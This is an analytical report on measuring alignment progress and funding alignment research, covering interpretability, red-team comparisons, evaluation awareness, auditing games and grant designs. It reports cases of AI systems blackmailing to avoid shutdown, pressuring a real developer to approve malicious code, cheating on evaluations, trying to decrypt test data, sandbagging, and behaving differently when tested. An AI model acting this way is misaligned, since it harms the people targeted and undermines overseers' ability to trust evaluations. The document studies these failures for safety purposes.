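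The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward honest or readable text, so the description may be untrue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

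Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. So Anthropic is about to miss its goal if "by 2027" meant the start of the year, and has another year if it meant the end. The change of direction may help in that time, because Amodei's goal was to detect problems, and a tool can do that without a complete theory of the model.

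### Is the obstacle real?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other members of the team, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Two leading teams reached the same conclusion, which is some evidence that full understanding was further off than they had hoped. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the teams follow each other's work. The speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* named Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

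One researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks the field has misunderstood what makes neural networks hard to interpret. Many researchers believed that a network with more concepts than neurons mixes unrelated concepts together, which they call superposition. They concluded that nobody could read the neurons directly, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts first. Anthropic found its 30 million features this way.

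In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the evidence for superposition came largely from faults in older models and from weak tools. Almost none of the neurons made sense in the last layer of an image-recognition network that the field had long relied on. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Understanding single neurons does not explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

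If Cammarata is right, the obstacle was partly the approach researchers had chosen, and Anthropic and DeepMind turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming easier. Other researchers are still working on it, so the field still has that option. But a team inside a company that releases a new model every few months has good reasons to choose tools it can use now.

### Anthropic's other safety dates

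Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published safety goals with target dates, and these give a cleaner comparison because one organization set and judged them all. One goal concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model or its filters into giving dangerous help. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it wanted to have an internal method by January 1, 2027 that found them at least as well as all these people combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of success.

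Anthropic finished in October, almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The comparison left out chemical weapons, which were part of the original goal. Anthropic also graded its own work, though the system could still have lost.

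Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which was about upholding the constitution, the company's public statement of how Claude should behave. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic kept the constitution up to date, measured models against it and used interpretability evidence in its assessments. It also tested its safety arguments with deliberately flawed models, though less extensively than it had intended. A check on samples of its training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment.

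Anthropic had said it would try not to weaken goals merely because it couldn't meet them. Retiring this goal doesn't clearly break that rule, since the company had done most of the listed work. The jailbreak goal specified a result and an opponent to beat, but this goal had a flaw: nearly all of its parts were activities, and the company could have completed every one without learning whether Claude had become better aligned.

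A third goal, on extreme security measures, had an ordinary delay. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved its deadline from May 15 to September 30, 2026 so that the staff could work on broader security improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal, although it had postponed the physical security controls to do other work.

### Comparing the causes

The three large efforts changed for different reasons, and ARIA and Anthropic each had more than one.

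| Effort | Goal and date | Revision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027 | Team disbanded, May 2024 | Lost backing |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Useful AI under mathematical guarantees, in a program ending in 2027 | £18 million moved to tools, applications moved toward cybersecurity | Faster AI progress and less prospect of international agreement |
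| Anthropic's interpretability research | Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | From full understanding to tools for near-term safety work | Scientific difficulty, and models that reveal less of their reasoning |

A loss of backing is the easiest of these causes to spot early. If OpenAI had published the team's share of its chips every quarter, the gap would have been obvious within months, long before anyone could judge the research. Outsiders can also follow a change in the environment through measurements such as METR's. A scientific obstacle is harder to see, because the people who know most about it are those doing the work, and they may honestly disagree, as Lindsey and Cammarata do.

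Organizations also have a reason to blame a changed plan on AI moving faster than expected, which is less embarrassing than admitting that their method did not work or that they stopped paying for it. One way to check this explanation is to ask whether the plan would have changed if AI had not advanced. ARIA would probably have run its competition, because general-purpose models would still have lacked the skills it wanted to pay for. Superalignment's shortage of chips had little to do with surprising progress. Anthropic's researchers would still have struggled to get a complete account of a model, although they might have kept trying for longer with fewer incidents to investigate.

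Faster progress also helped one of the two surviving programs and made the other's work harder. ARIA benefited when AI companies began to build a part it had planned to buy, much as the Human Genome Project became cheaper when sequencing machines improved. Interpretability researchers study the models themselves, so with each new generation they must explain a larger and less open system.

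## Can alignment progress be measured well enough to set milestones?

OpenAI, ARIA and Anthropic all changed their alignment plans before outsiders could judge how much progress they had made. Clearer promises would have helped, but the harder problem is that researchers have no good measure of what funders care about most, which is whether a system will behave as intended in untested situations. They can grade some parts of alignment work, such as whether an auditor finds a flaw planted in a model.

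### Which problems can research solve?

Richard Nelson had contrasted the Moon landing with America's failure to fix its ghettos, and he later explained the difference more precisely with Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University. Their 2008 essay in Nature, *Three rules for technological fixes*, compares vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both but have improved vaccination far more. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) draws the same contrast between great advances against disease and little progress in education.

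Sarewitz and Nelson set three conditions for expecting research to solve a problem. First, the technology must embody the link from cause to effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home. Second, people must be able to judge the effects by clear criteria, such as the number of measles cases. Third, the research must improve a technical core that already exists. Vaccine developers have been refining one basic idea for two centuries, but teachers have no comparable core.

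ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presents the conditions as a guide to where policymakers should invest and what they should expect. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat them as a screening step in a longer process of choosing technologies. The conditions fit the historical programs fairly well.

| Program | Technology embodies cause and effect | Clear criteria | Existing core | Result |
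|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes, once defined | Yes | Early |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | On time |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | No | Worked, no fixed date |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes for vaccines, no for delivery | Yes | Yes | Vaccines fast, doses late |
| National Ignition Facility | Not in 2012 | Yes | Yes | Ten years late |
| Alzheimer's by 2025 | Partly | No | Partly | Missed |
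| War on Cancer | No | No | No | Missed |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | No | Missed |

The Manhattan Project succeeded although nobody had built a reactor when it began, so the third condition is not strictly necessary for a sponsor willing to pay for several approaches at once. The ignition program had a precise definition of success and a laser that worked, but its scientists could not predict how the fuel would collapse. Programs are also easier to score once their outcomes are known, so the pattern is only a rough guide.

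### How alignment fares

Alignment partly meets the first condition. Training changes the numbers inside a model, and every copy has exactly the same changes, so training is more like a vaccine than a reading lesson. But its effect depends heavily on the situation the model is in.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations. That had worked well enough when people mainly used the models for chat. Anthropic then tested the models as agents, which take actions with software tools, in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that where safety training is limited, a model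 falls back on patterns from its initial training text, including science fiction about hostile machines.

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, experiments cannot fully explain why such behavior emerges or prevent it with confidence.

The third condition looks better. Developers share standard training methods, such as learning from human feedback and from examples of good behavior, and can improve them. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But the researchers don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable, and they call the alignment of superintelligent systems an unsolved problem.

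The remaining requirement is clear criteria. Alignment researchers have many tests, but a model can score well on them for reasons other than being better aligned.

### A better score without a better model

Anthropic first tried to stop the misbehavior by training on dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

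| Added training material | Tokens | Misbehavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI refuses to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

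The last two rows have the same score, so a funder who had set a milestone of 1% would have paid equally for either model. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior on a separate set of automated audits, while the model trained on advice did better on them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas before releasing it, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

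Kutasov and colleagues add that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect, because the test stops working as a warning. This is worse than the usual gaming of research targets, which leaves the funder with a working measure.

A funder can keep the test separate from the training, as Anthropic did with its audits. But even a held-out test becomes less reliable with use, because each time researchers choose between two methods by comparing their scores, they fit their work a little more closely to that test. Publishing a test also makes it less reliable, since descriptions of it may end up in a later model's training data. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas.

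### How much can a clean result show?

Suppose a model has an independent probability *p* of misbehaving on each run of a test. The chance that it behaves well in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect score. A model that behaves well in 1,000 runs could therefore still fail about 0.3% of the time, or up to about 3,000 times in a million similar situations.

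To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. This is sometimes feasible because AI systems can run many tests automatically. The more serious difficulty is that the calculation covers only situations similar to those in the test, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

### When a model suspects a test

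Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to the way people in psychology experiments change their behavior because they know they are being studied. A model might also behave well in a test strategically, to get released or to avoid further training that would change its goals.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of its test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

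The 96% of runs in which a model suspects a test can still be informative, because a model can consider the possibility and then behave as it would anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its constitution. In the worst case, though, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 clean runs carry any information about its behavior elsewhere. Those 40 runs can rule out only failure rates above about 7%, while 1,000 informative runs could rule out rates above about 0.3%.

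Anthropic has a narrower measure. Its investigators use interpretability tools to look inside the model during audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

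A funder could ask a team to measure how differently a model behaves when it suspects a test. That difference would make a better target than test awareness itself. More capable models will probably get better at spotting tests, and a model that notices a test but behaves the same way poses no problem for the tester. The measurement would be imperfect, because scenarios that look like tests may also differ from the others in other ways.

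Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found so much awareness of being tested that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside testers need deeper access to models because of evaluation awareness.

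### Bad behavior is better evidence than good behavior

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

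In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a fully simulated setting. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which could excuse its attacks, but it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behavior in models from other companies, and they advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

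A bad test result is stronger evidence about a model than a good one. If a model attacks people it has little reason to think are imaginary, the attack reveals something about the model, whereas a model that behaves well may only have noticed it was being tested. Test results are therefore much better suited to a go/no-go milestone that stops a release after a bad result than to a milestone that pays for a good one.

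The same incident shows how hard it is to credit anyone with an improvement. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigators' tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models could be better trained or better at recognizing tests. A team might have met a milestone of halving the rate of such attacks without anyone knowing which of these improvements the funder had paid for.

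### METR's review of a risk report

A funder might prefer an overall judgment to a single test score. Anthropic publishes one in its regular risk reports. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the judgment into claims and supports each with several arguments. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company does not know about. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests.

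The company states these claims in phrases such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", much like the forecasts that reviewers gave the ignition program in 2012. It lists as the main weaknesses that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that models' abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company's rating for risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low".

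METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

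The review was fairly brief and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reasoning still matters for anyone who wants to use such ratings as milestones. If a rating is low because models are weak, it can stay low for years without any progress in alignment, or rise while alignment research is going well.

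Measures of capability also have problems. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds in July. Even with much more access to internal data, METR could not settle the question. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that finishes a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the test can look more capable than it is. Developers have also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software for testing those models, and IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a misaligned model could sabotage it.

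### Planted objectives

Researchers can grade an audit when someone already knows what it should find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden objective for an Anthropic exercise of this kind.

The team began with reward models, which predict human preferences in RLHF. It wrote documents describing 52 made-up quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong, and trained a model on them. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting all but a few of the quirks, and it exploited those few too. The model had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

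Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective by combining interpretability tools, attempts to provoke odd behavior, and searches of that data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. Auditors' access may matter as much as their skill.

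A milestone based on this design would have to include models with nothing wrong, since a method that flags every model would otherwise score perfectly. It would also need many more trials than Anthropic ran, because three successes out of three, all on one model, are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

The detection rate matters because it determines how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 80% of such objectives, a clean audit lowers the chance to

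(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2%.

If they catch only 30%, the chance falls to about 7%. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Anthropic made a claim of this kind in April 2026, arguing that its assessment would probably have caught Claude Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned. An auditing game can estimate the probability of catching a flaw, at least for flaws that people know how to plant.

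Auditors sometimes fail to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably tell them from the others.

A planted objective is also an imperfect stand-in for one that emerges by accident during ordinary training. Its makers chose it, described it in documents and installed it in a short period of training. An accidental objective might leave different traces, and nobody has a confirmed collection of such cases for comparison. Success in the game shows that auditors can find the kinds of flaws their colleagues thought of.

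### Proofs about software

Machine-checked proofs have the clearest test, because a small program accepts or rejects each one regardless of who wrote it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program relies on them for this reason. A funder can set a milestone such as proving that a particular file-handling program never reads outside its own memory. The AI system that writes the proof cannot get a better result by recognizing that it is being tested, because the result depends only on the proof.

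The weak point is the specification, which people still have to get right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such gaps are much harder to find in the specification for a power grid controller.

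Most alignment goals have no specification of this kind. Nobody can write a formula for "does what the user meant" or "does not mislead people". Proofs can limit the damage a misaligned system does through the software it writes, but more proofs would not show that AI systems had become more trustworthy.

### Tests run by outsiders

Tests that developers neither design nor see in advance avoid some of the problems with Anthropic's first attempt. A company cannot easily train on a scenario it hasn't seen, and a government institute has less reason than the company to want a good result.

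These tests are most useful for comparing models. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its output. Claude Opus 4.7 did not seem to do either. Such comparisons can support a milestone like "no worse than the previous model", even if nobody knows what absolute rate would be acceptable.

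AISI says its tests are limited by evaluation awareness, where models recognize that they are being tested, and by the small number of scenarios it can cover. Keeping test data secret offers only partial protection. During a web research benchmark, Opus 4.6 searched online for the answers and tried to decrypt the evaluation data. Outside evaluators also depend on AI companies for access, and the terms can restrict what they learn and publish.

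### Engineering, or one decisive test?

People who agree about these limits still disagree about how much they matter. Many researchers at AI companies see alignment as a form of engineering. Kutasov and colleagues describe a routine in which they guess what causes a bad behavior, run experiments to check the guess, look for a fix that improves a held-out test, and then apply the fix to a full-sized model while watching for surprises. Each test is flawed, but a team can replace a test that stops being useful with a better one, as engineers in other fields do. On this view, milestones only have to be good enough to guide the next round of work.

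Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposing view in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Researchers can learn from a weaker system's failures because those failures are survivable. If he is right, improving scores on weaker systems may not show whether a method will work on a system that capable, and the decisive test cannot be repeated.

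NASA could test the Saturn V without risking a crew, so it flew two before putting astronauts on board. Vaccine developers can learn from a trial because the volunteers resemble the people who will later get the vaccine. An alignment team has neither advantage if the dangerous system differs in important ways from everything the team has tested.

Defenders of the engineering view can reply that models improve in steps, so each new system is only somewhat stronger than one that people have already studied. The record is mixed. Chat-based safety training stopped being enough when models began to act as agents, and few people had planned for that. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues described their improved methods as standard practice at Anthropic, and two months later Mythos 5 attacked real people in AISI's exercise. Still, people noticed and studied both failures before they led to a catastrophe,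 which is how engineering is supposed to work.

Much of the dispute is about whether results from one generation of models predict the behavior of the next, which researchers can partly measure. Before training a new model, a team could publish the scores it expects on held-out tests run by outsiders, then compare them with the actual scores. The accuracy of these forecasts over many models would strengthen or weaken the case for the engineering view.

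Even accurate forecasts would be based on models too weak to gain much by deceiving their testers. A stronger model might have more to gain, and the earlier forecasts would include no example of how it would behave. Kutasov and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

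## Should alignment funding be organized around milestones?

Few funders of alignment research pay for results. Most ask for a plan and regular reports, then judge whether the work should continue. Their budgets are growing quickly. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

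### What funders ask for now

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The base grant is $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, and none of the announced conditions concerns research results.

These conditions make sense for a young organization, because the funder can check them within months and avoids paying for staff and chips that Resolution can't use. By contrast, OpenAI's Superalignment team had a public test of success but no secure supply of chips. But meeting hiring conditions doesn't show that the research is working. Resolution could recruit well, use all its computing power and receive the full amount while learning little of value. It plans to raise larger sums from other donors once it can show success,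 so the hardest judgment may come when those donors decide whether it has succeeded.

Most alignment grants are much smaller. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest in one of 21 research areas. The call described good proposals in detail but did not tie payment to progress.

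The UK-led Alignment Project has stricter terms. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who are designing incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford group trying to make training outcomes more predictable. The £27 million fund averages about £450,000 per project, and the institute tailors the mix of cash, computing credits and expert help to each one.

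Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applicants list their deliverables with a timeline, and AISI pays monthly in arrears after it receives a "milestone-based" report. Payment depends on the team submitting its report, and the guidance doesn't say that a missed milestone stops payment. When the project ends, staff check whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. AISI has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants, so a team can't count on good results earning it a second grant of the same kind.

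AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, moves faster. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, describes the first cycle. Each university could submit one five-page abstract, and selected teams presented at a "Pitch Day". Winners get up to $1.5 million and 12 months, then demonstrate their results to the program's governing council. New calls should follow about every six months.

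DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 challenges for these teams, five each in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Each is a question, such as how to build evaluations that credibly predict an AI agent's performance. None has a numerical target, which is surprising for an agency known for go/no-go milestones. DARPA also plans to revise the list every six months. This suits a fast-moving field, but there is a good chance that a 12-month project's question will change before the project ends.

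Two other funders do make later payments depend on progress. Schmidt Sciences funds projects of about three years through a series of one-year gifts, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Later gifts are "not assured" and depend on the team's progress toward the goals it proposed. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools that automate research and forecasting, allows similar tranches for longer or more expensive projects.

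| Grant or program | Size and length | Conditions on payment |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million; single projects last 6 months to 2 years | No published condition on progress |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Monthly, after a report on milestones |
| AI Forge, first cycle | Up to $1.5 million for 12 months | Demonstration at the end |
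| Schmidt Sciences | About 3 years | Each later year depends on progress |
| Foresight Institute | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Later tranches may depend on progress |

A drawback of short tranches is that a team with contingent one-year money may be able to offer its young researchers only one-year contracts. Schmidt Sciences will pay several years in advance for key posts where the law or a university's rules require it. For other posts, good candidates may prefer a more secure job.

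### The case for milestones

Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. If that is right, a funder can't wait for a five-year review to learn that a project has failed. Early tests would let the funder move staff and chips to a better project while there is still time for them to make a difference.

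Urgency also makes milestones harder to write. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist. A funder could hardly negotiate good pass marks in that time. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main limit on its growth. Quarterly reviews of 100 grants, at two days each, would take 800 working days a year, the full-time work of three or four people.

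The need for coordination is a better argument for milestones in some kinds of work than in others. The 60 Alignment Project teams have little reason to finish at the same time. But teams that test auditing methods have to wait for someone to build models with planted flaws, as the genome sequencers had to wait for maps.

Milestones can also make failure visible to people outside a program. Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* describes an American fusion machine that has been shut down since 2016. The Energy Department asked Congress for nearly $100 million for it in 2025 and still called it a world-leading facility for experiments. A public restart date would have made that description harder to defend.

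Visible progress may matter more as new donors arrive. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible large increase in donations, and many of the new donors will be unable to judge alignment research. They could rely on a passed test if someone outside the research team had set and graded it. Tom Kalil, a former White House science official, runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a partner in the Alignment Project. He wants donors to back AI moonshots and has written advice on whom to hire and how to judge success.

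### An Apollo or Manhattan Project for alignment

Some advocates want one large government program. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposes that the US government bring the leading AI companies into a joint venture. The government would require them to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and collaborate on alignment. It would also build data centers cut off from outside networks, let academics study large models there, and train its own models. Hammond would fund research through DARPA-style projects, competitions and focused research organizations, which are nonprofits set up to solve one technical problem.

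Most of this is infrastructure, and Congress could set dates for it because it is easy to tell whether a secure data center has opened. Hammond gives no test for whether the alignment research has succeeded, so his plan has the Manhattan Project's urgency and scale but nothing like the explosion that proved the bomb worked. To see dangers early, he also wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can afford. This would deliberately speed up capabilities, a risk he accepts.

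An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal makes the case in terms of national power, calling for a Manhattan Project to build AI systems that reliably serve American interests, because nobody yet knows how to keep advanced AI under human control.

Other proposals with the same name have a different goal. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In response, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argued that Apollo is a better model because it drew on the whole of society. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the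 alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). A deadline for AGI would leave alignment researchers with even less time.

*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a forum post, imagines a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and works backward to what it would need at the start, including a fairly small set of concepts, theories and tools that together give a rough route to aligned AGI. The planners of the genome project had such a route in 1990, unlike the people who promised a cure for cancer. Alignment researchers still disagree about which methods will work on systems smarter than people, so a crash program would have to begin by looking for a route.

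Leya Mohsin's essay *The Science of Moonshots* supports the same conclusion. As the Good Science Project summarizes it, the moonshots that succeeded had a clear end goal and a clear idea of how to get there. The newsletter also endorses a criticism of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, for having 26 challenges, too many for a moonshot. The same objection applies to AI Forge's 15 challenges if they are expected to work as a single moonshot. They work better as a list of topics that universities can bid on.

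### The case against milestones

The most basic objection to milestone funding is still that there is no agreed test for alignment. DARPA's report on AI Forge acknowledges that current benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, and several of its challenges are to develop better ones. This is a reason to fund better measurements before tying payments to them.

Milestones can also lock a field into today's methods, because people can write precise targets only for methods they already understand. Suppose that in 2025 a funder had paid an interpretability team by the number of "features" it identified in a model. The team would have had a reason to keep counting features even after Anthropic and Google DeepMind found tools they thought more useful. Open Philanthropy doubts that any existing technique will stay reliable far beyond human-level AI. It thinks finding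 techniques that do will take fundamental research and is unlikely to be a straightforward engineering challenge. It also acknowledges that even its list of 21 research areas leans toward subjects its reviewers know.

Milestone payments also favor low-risk projects, as Manso's model predicts, and so can the selection of grantees. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research on systems of many AI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks reviewers whether the proposed milestones are both ambitious and achievable in the time available. Achievability is much easier to judge than ambition because reviewers can look at a team's earlier work, so cautious plans have an advantage.

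### How far do a few successes justify many failures?

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organization was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. In this "hits-based" view, a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, still takes this approach, although it expects many of its grants to perform about as planned.

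A funder who expects most of the value to come from a few major successes should care about the best outcome in the portfolio and tolerate failure in most of it. If 60 independent projects each have a 5% chance of a major success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Milestones that push every team toward low-risk work could raise the number of modest successes but lower the chance of a major one.

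The same arithmetic makes the approach hard to check. A funder with 20 such projects would have no major success 36% of the time even if the 5% figure were correct, so a run of failures could mean bad luck or bad judgment. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post, proposed a study to count the successes. Without such a count, a funder could excuse any record by saying it expected most of its projects to fail.

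A discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more serious problem that grants for risk reduction can do harm. An investor in a company can lose only the money invested, but a grant can, for example, pay for a dangerous machine-learning experiment, spread hazardous information or speed up the race between AI companies. A funder can therefore accept a 95% chance that a project achieves nothing, but should separately assess how likely it is to make things worse. Reviewing possible harms before awarding a grant would protect exploration better than milestones would, because it doesn't require particular ideas to succeed.

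### Choosing a design for the work

Funders can choose designs other than a strict schedule or full discretion for researchers. They can also combine designs, for instance by making one tranche of funding conditional on a go/no-go test.

| Design | Work it suits | Main weakness in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | Tools, datasets and computing centers that other teams are waiting for | AI systems may change before the date |
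| Go/no-go tests | Methods with a test that outsiders can grade | A bad test ends good projects or rewards the wrong skill |
| Capability-linked milestones | Safeguards needed before AI reaches a stated ability | People may disagree about when it got there |
| Prizes | Problems with an objective answer and many possible solvers | Only the winner recovers its costs |
| Conditional tranches | Projects whose needs or prospects will soon be clearer | Staff cannot plan beyond the next payment |
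| Focused research organizations | One large engineering problem that suits neither a university laboratory nor a company | The founding goal may go out of date |

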